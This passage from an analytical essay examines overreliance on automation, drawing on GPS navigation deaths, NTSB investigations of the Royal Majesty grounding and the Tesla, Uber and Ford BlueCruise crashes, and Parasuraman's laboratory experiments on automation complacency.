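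The next ten kilometres are much harder to explain. At 50 km/h they take 12 minutes, and driving on a railway line must feel very different from driving on a motorway. The driver may have noticed and been unable to get off the track, or may have kept believing that the road was just bad. The account is too short to show which, and only the second would be uncritical reliance.

Three other drivers in the collection also followed railway tracks that ran beside a road, all in the evening. Lin and colleagues suspect that a technique called map matching contributed. Satellite positions are slightly inaccurate, so the device moves the car's symbol to the nearest road on the map. This normally corrects the car's position, but when the car is on a railway line beside a road, the screen shows it on the road, and a driver who checks the screen doesn't see the mistake.

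In the checking rule, looking at the screen has a d of about zero here, and it is worse than not checking if it leads the driver to stop looking out of the window. Lin and colleagues propose that the device should prompt the driver to look outside when it detects a small, persistent mismatch.

A woman who died on a motorway made a mistake much like the one at the railway. The instruction at a roundabout was to take the first left, meaning the first legal left. Driving at night, she followed it literally and turned onto a motorway exit ramp, into oncoming traffic. To say she followed the device blindly is to assume she could have known that the ramp didn't count. No-entry signs could have made that clear, but the summary of her case doesn't mention whether there were any or whether she could see them.

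### Two collapsed bridges

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. According to McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023), Google Maps directed him over a bridge that had collapsed, and he fell about 20 feet. He drowned in Snow Creek. Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press that state troopers had found no barriers or warning signs there, and that no public body maintained the bridge.

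His family sued Google and the companies they hold responsible for the bridge in September 2023. According to the family, the bridge had been down since 2013, and that night it was raining and the road was unlit. If so, watching the road would have helped very little at normal speed. To avoid driving off a missing bridge in the dark, a driver has to go slowly enough on every unfamiliar road to stop within the reach of the headlights, which is possible but makes every journey longer.

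Comparing two navigation apps would have been a better check, though few people would have thought of it. WCNC Charlotte, a local television station, reviewed screenshots of the place and found that MapQuest showed a gap between two unconnected roads where Google Maps showed none. Comparing apps takes longer than a glance but less time than telephoning the road authority. On the numbers used earlier, a glance was worthwhile and a call wasn't, so comparing apps would be borderline for a ten-minute drive home through a suburb. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Paxson was complacent.

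Google had a much easier way to check the route, because a Hickory resident used the "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that Google Maps was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. She wrote again two months later. Schoenbaum reported that an email from Google in November 2020 confirmed that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The family says Google took no further action. Hiru News, repeating an SFGATE story about the lawsuit, wrote that the app kept routing traffic over the bridge until that Thursday, which would be almost a year after Paxson's death.

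Drivers who use Google Maps might well assume that the company removes a missing bridge from its routes once residents report it. If the family is right, Google failed to do so for two years. During that time the app looked as dependable as before, and no driver could have learned of the failure from using it.

The other bridge was near Bareilly in northern India. In November 2024, three men on their way to or from a wedding died when their car fell from the unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river. Floods had brought down part of the bridge earlier that year. According to Daily Mirror's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*, a reprint of a BBC report, local people knew this and avoided the bridge, but the three men came from outside the area and there were no barricades or signs. Police said they believed Google Maps had led the men there.

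The reports disagree about the time of the accident, so it is unclear what the driver could see. The Tribune's *Misled by GPS, car falls into river in UP's Bareilly; 3 dead* puts it at around 10 in the morning. Heren (2024), in *Three cousins die after Google Maps 'told them to drive off unfinished bridge'*, describes a return from the wedding at night in fog. The time matters greatly in judging the driver. In clear daylight, a driver watching the road might have seen the gap in time, so failing to see it would need explaining. If it was night and foggy, the case is similar to the one in Hickory.

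The two bridge cases also help explain why 78% of the drivers in the 2017 collection were outside their home area. People who lived near either bridge could check the route without effort, because they would almost always remember that the bridge was down. Visitors wouldn't know this, and they are also more likely to need the device.

The 78% figure is based on only about 100 incidents, because the coders couldn't tell where the driver came from in 37% of stories. It also can't show whether visitors are at greater risk unless we know how much of all navigation use happens away from home. If visitors made half of all journeys with a navigation system, their journeys would be about three and a half times as risky as locals' journeys, but if they made 78% of them, the risk would be the same. Lin and colleagues recognise that people probably use navigation more outside their home region, but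 they couldn't measure how much more.

### Who is liable for a wrong route

The lawsuit over the Hickory bridge accuses Google of negligence. In a newsletter for business law teachers, McGraw Hill treats the case as a question of whether Google owed drivers a duty of care. If Google did, the reports from 2020 would matter a lot, because it is much easier to blame a company for ignoring a specific warning than for failing to inspect every bridge in the country. Google's spokesman expressed sympathy to the family and said the company aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit. The family's claims have not been established in court.

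The outcome of a case like this can depend on how carefully the driver checked. North Carolina is one of the few American states where people whose own carelessness contributed to an accident generally can't recover damages for ordinary negligence, so a court there could have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have seen the gap. The lawsuit also alleges gross negligence, and the rule doesn't normally protect a defendant from that claim.

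Police in India opened a case against four engineers from the public works department, which is responsible for roads. Reports conflict on whether the case also names a Google Maps official. Rediff (2024) reported that a regional officer of Google Maps was under investigation but not yet named in the case, whereas ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* lists the regional manager among the accused. Google said it was assisting the authorities, according to The Standard's *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024). After the deaths, the department put barriers on the bridge and Google removed the route. No charge sheet or court decision seems to have appeared since.

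People also disputed whether Indian consumer law applies to map apps. According to Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate*, one side argued that Google Maps is a service under the Consumer Protection Act 2019, and the other replied that the act doesn't cover it because users pay nothing. It would be odd if the answer settled how careful a map company should be, since drivers depend on a free map as much as on a paid one and are in the same danger if either leads them to a missing bridge.

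### Drivers who pass a sign

Drivers are much easier to blame for following a wrong route when a sign warns against it. In Wingate, North Carolina, residents complained that navigation systems were sending vehicles up a gravel road marked "Dead End Private Road". One resident, Olin Austin, described an ambulance that kept reaching the dead end until neighbours persuaded the crew to follow them to the patient. WSOC-TV's *‘Man could have died’* reports that a journalist from the station tested Google Maps and got directions along that road.

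Still, the ambulance crew may not have seen the sign as contradicting the device. Some patients live on private roads, so a crew that refused to enter them would sometimes fail to reach a patient. The sign would be strong evidence that the device was wrong only to somebody who already knew that the address was elsewhere.

It is harder to explain why drivers went past Austin's other sign. He put up "Road Closed Do Not Enter" on a private road across his farm, which the app treated as a way through to the highway, and he said he still got a lot of delivery drivers, many of them driving fast. The sign was clear evidence against the route and took only a moment to read. Some drivers perhaps didn't see it, and others may have seen it and decided that the shortcut was worth the risk of an argument with him. But this looks like automation bias, and it is among the better evidence for it on the roads.

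*Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article by the Swiss national research funder SNSF, describes a steep gravel hiking trail in Herisau where cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck on their way to a residential street, although the trail is closed to vehicles. The article attributes this to drivers who blindly follow their navigation instructions and don't pay attention to signs. This example is an illustration based on what residents told a Swiss broadcaster, not a research finding.

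The research, by Eve Schade, Gian-Luca Savino and their colleagues in St. Gallen, covers 90 incidents from 2010 to 2023 that they found in English-language reports. Johannes Schöning, who leads the project, also co-wrote the 2017 study. Half of the traffic disruptions were jams, and a third came from heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads not built for them. Reports of drivers breaking traffic rules were less common. Schade describes such a search as a good indication of how society perceives a problem, a more modest claim than saying it shows how drivers behave.

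In many of these incidents the driver lost nothing by trusting the device. A motorist who leaves a jammed motorway and drives through a village may get home sooner, while the villagers can't get out of their driveways. Under the checking rule, a selfish driver would have no reason to check, because L falls on somebody else. The St. Gallen team would like apps to give more information about each route, so that a lorry driver could choose to sit in traffic for ten more minutes rather than go through a quiet residential area.

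In November 2023, Google Maps offered motorists returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave desert. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) reports that Google apologised, but that an Arizona sheriff was warning people about the app again in the summer of 2026. Drivers can see that a track is unpaved without a sign. But when an app sends several cars down the same track, each driver also sees others taking it, and may not realise that they are all following the same app.

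The OECD database entry *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* lists news reports from February 2025 of navigation apps leading tourists and ride-share passengers into areas of Rio de Janeiro held by drug gangs, where several were shot dead. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is a weak source for the details. If it is broadly right, the streets may have looked drivable, and asking somebody local before setting out would have been a more useful check than watching the road.

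### Did these drivers trust blindly?

Journalists often tell these stories as a lesson about blind trust. In *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*, Borchers introduces the 158 incidents by saying that satellite navigation is simple and useful if you don't rely on it blindly. Witnesses in the original news reports say similar things and wonder how anybody could keep driving into a puddle that never seemed to end.

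Some of the stories do fit the idea of trust without supervision. A woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." Her explanation nearly matches Taddeo's definition of trust and also gives her reason for trusting. A person in Belgium who meant to drive to a nearby railway station ended up in Croatia after passing traffic signs in several languages. Another driver entered a motorway by the wrong ramp and drove 48 km on the wrong side.

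The long journeys are the most convincing cases, because they weaken Neville Moray's objection that even a perfectly attentive person will sometimes be looking elsewhere. If each glance at the road has a 9% chance of revealing that something is wrong, the chance of missing it in 50 independent glances is 0.91⁵⁰, or less than 1%. Real glances aren't independent, since a driver who has misunderstood the situation may misread every sign in the same way. But somebody who drives across several countries by accident has had far more than 50 chances to notice the mistake.

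Many of the other incidents are better described as distraction than as blind trust. Twenty-one of the fatal ones, nearly half, involved distraction. In five of these the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for the journey, and one driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The device's route may have been fine in such cases, but the driver was paying too much attention to the device, and checking the screen more would have made things worse.

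Lin and colleagues found that distraction was significantly associated with more serious incidents, and they take it to be a cause. It plausibly is, but some of the association could come from differences in how incidents are investigated. The police investigate a death much more thoroughly than a scraped wall, so a reporter is more likely to learn that the driver in a fatal crash was looking at a screen.

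Unclear or oversimplified guidance explains another group of 18 incidents. Drivers often had to work out what the device meant, and they sometimes got it wrong. One driver ignored a "Yield" sign at an unusual junction because the screen showed only that she should go straight on, and she hit a cyclist. "Automation bias" seems a fair description, since she gave the screen too much weight. The woman at the roundabout, by contrast, may have had only the instruction to rely on.

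Ordinary driving looks different from either group. Barry Brown and Eric Laurier observed people's everyday use of navigation systems and interviewed them about it. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, drivers had what Brown and Laurier call "normal troubles" with destinations, routes, maps and sensors, the timing of instructions, and the inflexibility of the device. They complained about out-of-date maps and wanted more choice of routes. They also left the planned route on purpose, and the device failed to adapt.

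Drivers who notice that a map is old, or that a route is worse than the one they know, and overrule the device are supervising it. If such drivers are typical, people easily catch most navigation errors, which then never become more than an annoyance. Neither deliberate detours nor inaccurate positioning appeared as a cause in the 158 stories, which also suggests that drivers cope well with the problems they meet every day.

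But an ethnographic study by Gilly Leshed and colleagues found that drivers who use navigation systems become disengaged from their surroundings. Both findings can be true. A driver may pay little attention to the scenery and still know that the left turn on the way to work is always jammed at eight o'clock. In an unfamiliar place, the same driver has nothing to compare the route with, so the habit of not looking around does more harm.

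The news stories can't show how common it is for drivers to follow navigation systems without watching the road, because they include only the failures. Suppose 1,000 drivers each receive a dangerous instruction. Nine hundred are watching the road and catch the error nine times in ten, so 90 of them have an accident. The other 100 aren't watching, and all of them have an accident. More than half of the accidents would then involve drivers who weren't watching, even though they made up only a tenth of all the drivers. Newspaper reports about the 90 who looked but missed the error would probably read just like the rest.

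Nobody can calculate a risk per journey from the 52 deaths either, because nobody has counted the safe trips. According to Savino, more than a billion people use navigation systems. The lives saved when these systems helped an ambulance or a lost hiker find the way are also uncounted. Newspapers favour fatal accidents, so the 28% of incidents that were fatal is probably too high a share. But when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to report that a navigation system was involved, and the collection misses such deaths. It also covers little of the world outside five English-speaking countries, which supplied 97% of the stories.

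Finally, much of the evidence comes from people with a reason to blame the device. Police caught one man driving the wrong way on an Australian highway for more than 10 km, and he blamed his navigation system. He may have been telling the truth, but a driver who had been half asleep would also have a reason to say this to the police. A screenshot or a record of the route can sometimes show what the device displayed, but not where the driver was looking.

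## Accident investigations of ships, aircraft and partly automated cars

Official investigators can often establish facts that newspapers know only from the driver's account. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates serious accidents at sea, in the air and on the roads. Its staff download recorded data, test the equipment and question the people involved. They then work out what the operator could have known at each moment, and so which checks would have revealed the error. The Board names a probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them.

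### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night, in good visibility, it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

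Within an hour of departure, the antenna cable of the satellite receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its compass heading and its speed. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates, so it no longer corrected for wind and current. An east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a knot, too slowly for anyone to feel.

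The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm, and from then on displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in small characters. But it stood in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The officers all knew what the letters meant. They testified that they hadn't seen them on this voyage, although they took coordinates from the same small screen every hour.

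The autopilot could also have caught the fault, because the receiver marked its data as invalid. But STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, hadn't programmed it to read that mark. STN Atlas expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank positions or none at all, while Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would recognise the mark.

Investigators could time the failure to the minute because a device on the bridge logged course and speed data from the receiver. From 13:11 on the first day, it recorded a constant speed of 12.7 knots and a course that switched between two wrong values. It was still recording these values after the ship reached Boston. The officers had missed the fault for about 33 hours.

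The crew still checked the ship's position. They plotted it on a paper chart every hour, and the captain visited or telephoned the bridge several times during a watch. But they took the plotted positions from the faulty receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the screen. The autopilot also had an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. Once the receiver was estimating as well, it used the same compass and speed log as the autopilot. The two estimates agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm did not sound as the ship drifted away from both estimated positions.

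These checks had a d of about zero, as did the screen that showed a car on the road when it was on a railway line. They probably gave the master less reason to look for another check.

The crew could have checked the satellite position against the ship's Loran-C receiver, which worked out its position from radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The second officer testified that it was not his practice to do this. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then. He may have misremembered, or he may have been describing what he usually did. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

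Johnson, Shea and Holloway, in *The Role of Trust and Interaction in Global Positioning System Related Accidents*, call the ship's redundancy only "skin deep". They say each officer felt justified in using only the satellite receiver because he or she assumed the others were using different sources. If so, each officer trusted the receiver partly because of supervision by colleagues that wasn't taking place.

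### The cues the officers explained away

On the second evening the chief officer was expecting a buoy that marked the entrance to the traffic lanes for Boston. At about 18:45 the radar showed an object at the time, distance and bearing he had predicted. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the one he expected. He couldn't see it because of the glare of the setting sun, and he thought confirmation unnecessary because the displays showed the ship on course. When the master asked about the buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and he had detected it on radar.

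By bad luck, the ship had drifted about the distance between the two buoys, in roughly the direction that would make one look like the other. An officer who compared the radar with the satellite position at that moment would have found that they agreed.

The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had many more signs that the ship was off course. He never found the next buoy, though he had seen the buoys both by eye and on radar on earlier trips, but he told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar hadn't reflected the buoy. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. He had set the only radar in use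 to a range of 6 miles, and at 12 miles it would have shown him the island.

These cues should have counted for more together than separately. Suppose the officer began the watch thinking there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the displayed position was badly wrong. Suppose also that an officer who is on course fails to find a buoy 1 time in 20, and one who is far off course always fails. Missing the buoy then raises that chance to about 2%. If unfamiliar red lights are 50 times as likely off course as on it, seeing them as well raises it to about 50%. An officer who explains each cue away and then forgets it is back at 1 in 1,000 before the next one. The numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, the missing buoy alone would have justified spending a minute checking the Loran-C receiver.

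Another safeguard, the depth alarm, normally sounded when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. Investigators found it set to zero, as it would be in harbour, and therefore useless. At the usual setting it might have given up to 40 minutes' warning.

The NTSB suggested that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the receiver had been reliable for three and a half years. The signal had sometimes dropped out for a few minutes, but when it did, the loud position alarm usually sounded and the map on the radar screen jumped about. The officers had handled these failures well, and they seem to have concluded that the position was good as long as no alarm sounded. The Board called this "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry. The officers relied only on the alarm, which was the backup to the main indication of a fault, the letters on the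 receiver.

The Board found that the probable causes were the officers' "overreliance" on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, defects in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The Board's "overreliance" is an everyday term that covers much of what Taddeo would call unjustified trust. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly. But the company did not conclude that the system should be easier to oversee, and the autopilot could not compare the two receivers.

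A smaller grounding, described by Johnson and colleagues, is harder to judge. In 2006, a New Zealand skipper was steering past rocks that his GPS unit showed safely to one side. As far as he knew, the unit had always been accurate. He said he was about to look at a paper chart when a lookout saw broken water, and about ten seconds later the boat hit a rock. The official report blamed overreliance on GPS. But if he was about to check the chart, he may only have misjudged when to do it, and the grounding alone doesn't show how often he normally checked.

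### How complacency became a cause of air accidents

In 1976, NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and air traffic controllers. Charles Billings and colleagues, who worked on the system, treated complacency as one of the causes of the incidents. They defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state.

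The definition of complacency combines a feeling, a way of behaving and a judgement that the person's assumption was unjustified. A report written after a frightening incident is decent evidence of how the pilot behaved but poor evidence of how the pilot felt, because by then the pilot knows how things turned out. Voluntary reports also can't show how common complacency is, because pilots don't report lapses they never noticed.

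Formal accident reports also described crews as complacent. In February 1984 a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 landed at Kennedy Airport in New York too fast and too far along the runway, and ran off the end into shallow water. Everyone survived. The crew had left the speed to the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a selected speed. The NTSB blamed the crew's disregard for procedures, their decision to continue the landing and their overreliance on the autothrottle. It suggested that the crew might tend to be complacent and to depend too much on automated systems.

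This autothrottle had malfunctioned recently, so its probability of failure (p) was known to be high, and the crew could check the speed by glancing at a dial. This makes it a clearer case of unjustified trust than the Royal Majesty, whose officers had some reason to trust their receiver. But it is less typical, and a good record can't have led this crew to stop checking. They may have been busy with other parts of the landing, or used to leaving the speed to the autothrottle.

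The NTSB cited this accident in the Royal Majesty report, along with two others in which pilots failed to monitor their instruments during automated flight. It also cited the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet near Detroit, whose pilots tried to take off with the wing flaps and slats wrongly set. The pilots had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the settings, much as the ship's officers relied on their alarm.

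Some accidents with automation have more to do with display design than with complacency. In 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountainside while approaching Strasbourg. Its pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but they confused two display modes and entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The two displays looked almost identical, so a pilot could have checked the number carefully and still taken it for the right one. Changing the display would have helped that crew more than telling them to check more often.

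### Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's test car

Partly automated cars put ordinary drivers in the position of the ship's officers, with much less time to react. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (Banks, Shaw and Large) reports that the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, or about 1% of the time.

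That figure shows that he disregarded Tesla's instruction to keep his hands on the wheel, but not where he was looking, since a driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, attributed the crash mainly to human error and supposed that he had been distracted for an extended period. In 2017 the NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention due to overreliance, but it also held that Tesla's design had contributed by allowing him to disengage from driving for so long.

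Banks and colleagues mention a calculation that automated cars would have to drive 725,000 miles on representative roads without a crash before one could say with 99% confidence that they crash less often than human drivers. For fatal crashes alone, the distance would be 300 million miles, which is farther than any owner drives.

There is better evidence about attention from a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road away from a crosswalk, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to supervise the system from the driver's seat. Investigators found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, according to Automotive Fleet's *NTSB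 Proposed Tightened Regulations for Autonomous Vehicle Tests*. Police had determined that she was watching an episode of the television show *The Voice*. She was only about 45 minutes into her shift, Transport Topics reported, and an NTSB engineer called her condition "automation complacency".

The system she was supposed to supervise had serious defects. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it could not consistently classify Herzberg as a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle. 1.2 seconds before the impact, it identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. At the impact speed of 39 mph, a car covers about 21 metres in that time.

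Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Uber did not let its own system brake hard at once in an emergency either, and relied on the operator to do so, a task people do badly. The Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the crash. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reports that the car avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations Volvo ran with that braking switched on.

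The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the immediate cause. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against their automation complacency among the contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green disputes the Board's order of blame. He points out that the vehicle had completed 72 routine runs of the test route, and he considers a loss of vigilance after that inevitable. By the rule of three, 72 faultless runs show only that the failure rate is below about 4% per run, with 95% confidence, which is far from enough to justify watching television at the wheel. But Uber had the records and the engineers, so it was much better placed than an operator to know how little 72 runs proved.

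### Ford's BlueCruise

The most detailed record of a driver's attention so far comes from Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (March 2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

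In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, a camera on the steering column recorded where the driver was looking. During the last five seconds he looked towards the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, while the car covered about 167 metres. Otherwise he mostly looked at the central screen. He told police he had been following navigation directions to a charging station, and the Board thought the navigation system had probably distracted him.

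The car's monitoring system nevertheless classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in those five seconds. It was designed to warn a driver who looked away continuously for more than five seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the road only about 4% of the time and never get a warning.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about automation than the one in San Antonio because it has more possible explanations. The driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Anyone that drunk might have hit the stopped cars in an ordinary vehicle. She was probably also using her phone. Ford's system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, so it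 could have registered her as attentive while she looked at the phone. This is another way a driver can pass the monitor's checks without watching the road.

Both drivers needed to watch for stationary vehicles, the hazard that their cars handled worst. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. This was meant to prevent sudden braking for bridges and road signs. Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current emergency braking to identify a stationary vehicle reliably in such conditions either. The owner's manual gave general warnings but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

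Ford's choice is understandable, since braking for nothing on a motorway can also cause crashes. But it removes errors that would have reminded drivers to stay alert. A driver can go months without meeting a stopped car in a fast lane, and the system will seem excellent throughout. When one appears, p jumps from near 0 to near 1.

In each crash, a car just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle, which suggests that an attentive driver had a chance of avoiding it. But the car ahead may have blocked the Ford driver's view until it swerved, leaving less time to react than the driver ahead had.

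The recordings have gaps as well. A photograph from two seconds before the San Antonio crash shows the driver facing forward, with his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open, so the gaze measurements may not be exact. The part of the car meant to store what its forward sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, and no federal rule required it to. Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum.

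The Board recommended that Ford make its driver monitoring add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish glances at the road from glances at a phone. It also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring and data recording in all new cars with systems like BlueCruise. NHTSA's defects office had opened its own investigation, according to WardsAuto, and in January 2025 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

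### Is complacency just hindsight?

Green calls "automation complacency" folk psychology that puts the fault in the operator's head. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel had argued more generally in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that complacency and similar terms replace one label with another instead of breaking behaviour down into measurable parts. If an investigator says an officer missed a warning because he was complacent, and then cites the missed warning to show that he was complacent, no evidence could prove the explanation wrong.

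Hindsight makes this worse, because an investigator knows which of many signals mattered and the operator didn't at the time. The label also tends to end the inquiry at the operator. Banks and colleagues cite Dekker's view that an investigation should start from human error, because the error itself needs explaining.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that trust in automation and related concepts are scientific, because researchers can define and measure them separately from the outcome. To measure complacency, an experimenter can count how often someone looks at an instrument before anything has gone wrong, and compare this with how often they should look. If people who look less often don't miss more failures, that is evidence against the theory. Neville Moray's objection still applies to how researchers set the standard for looking, but it doesn't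 make the measurement circular.

This reply seems right about laboratories, and it also helps sort the evidence from accidents. The second officer's habit of not checking the satellite position against Loran-C would have been bad even if the ship had reached Boston safely. The same is true of watching television in a test car. We can call these people complacent without knowing how their journeys ended. The chief officer's mistake over the buoy is different, because the radar had shown him what he expected to see, and hardly anyone would have criticised him if the ship had not run aground.

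The reply does not answer Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about blame, however. Investigators can correctly measure that an operator looked at the road too little and still be wrong to end their explanation there. In San Antonio, the driver looked away too much and the design of Ford's system let him, and only Ford could change that design for every other driver.

The Ford data come close to what Parasuraman and colleagues asked for, since the camera measured the driver's gaze before the impact. But the car stored those measurements only because there was a crash or sudden braking, so there are no equivalent measurements from uneventful drives. Without them, we can't tell whether this driver, who looked at the road for 0.4 seconds out of five, was unusually careless or was typical of BlueCruise users and unlucky. Ford does collect data from some cars during ordinary driving, including alerts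 to drivers whose eyes are off the road. Those alerts wouldn't show how common his behaviour is, because a driver who glances up every few seconds never sets one off.

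## Laboratory experiments on supervising automated systems

In a laboratory, psychologists can observe uneventful runs as well as failures, which isn't possible with Ford's crash recordings. They decide when the automation will fail, give different people different versions of it, and count the failures each person catches.

The classic experiments use a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. In one window, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre. In another, they pump fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level. A third window shows four gauges for temperature and pressure. A program monitors the gauges and corrects any fault it detects, but it sometimes misses one, and the participant must then notice the fault and press a key.

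### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, describe two such experiments with 40 people in all. The main one seems to be the experiment that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had reported a year earlier. Twenty-four adults each completed four half-hour sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks with 16 faults in each. The groups differed only in how reliable the monitoring program was:

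| Group | Faults the program caught, out of 16 | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The experimenters told all participants that the program was imperfect. They instructed participants to catch whatever it missed, but also to concentrate on steering and fuel.

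In the first ten minutes, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the variable groups caught significantly more of the faults the program missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80% of them, while the constant groups continued to catch few. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the program off, leaving all 16 faults in each block to the participants. The constant groups improved but did not catch up.

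The constant program's reliability made no significant difference. People whose program missed 7 faults in every 16 were about as poor at catching them as people whose program missed 2. The variable group had 4.5 missed faults per block on average, fewer than the group with the less reliable constant program, so it can't have done better just because it had more faults to practise on.

Parasuraman and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in steering, fuel management or speed of response, so the people who missed more faults gained nothing measurable in return. For them, c in the checking rule seems to have been close to zero, although a study with only 24 participants could easily have missed a small difference.

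The variable group's results partly answer Neville Moray's objection that even a perfectly attentive person will miss some faults. That group caught four faults in five without steering any worse, so most of the constant groups' misses were avoidable. The constant groups probably looked at the gauges less, but this is an inference from their misses, because the experimenters did not record where anyone was looking.

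Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that people form when they first encounter something and that hardens each time it behaves the same way. People have no reason to revise their first impression of a program whose reliability stays constant, but they do if it gets noticeably better or worse every ten minutes. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because any change in the program might have drawn people's attention back to the gauges, whatever they had concluded about the program.

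The simulator also gave participants no sign that they had missed a fault. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and if the participant missed it too, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. Someone who missed most of the faults could therefore finish the session thinking it had gone well.

### Why it takes more than one task

Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring was their only task, people were very efficient at catching faults the program missed, and it no longer mattered whether the program's reliability varied. So a program with constant reliability makes people inattentive only when something else also needs their attention.

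Participants in the simulator see the target drift away at once if they neglect the joystick, but usually nothing happens when they neglect the gauges, because the program deals with the fault. Someone who attends to whatever visibly needs it will therefore focus on the other tasks and give the gauges very little attention, without ever deciding to trust the program.

The experimenters assigned the competing tasks, but people outside a laboratory often find their own. A driver using hands-free cruise control on an empty motorway has almost nothing to do except monitor the system, which on this evidence people do well, at least for an hour or two. Monitoring gets worse when the driver picks up a phone or searches for a charging station.

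Handing a task to a program for a short time seems to do little harm. In another experiment in the 1992 report, a program took over one of three tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back, four times in a row. Participants were not significantly worse at the task after getting it back than before. However, they reported noticing only between a quarter and a half of the small lapses the experimenters had built into the program's work, depending on the task.

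### When the gauges contradict the aid

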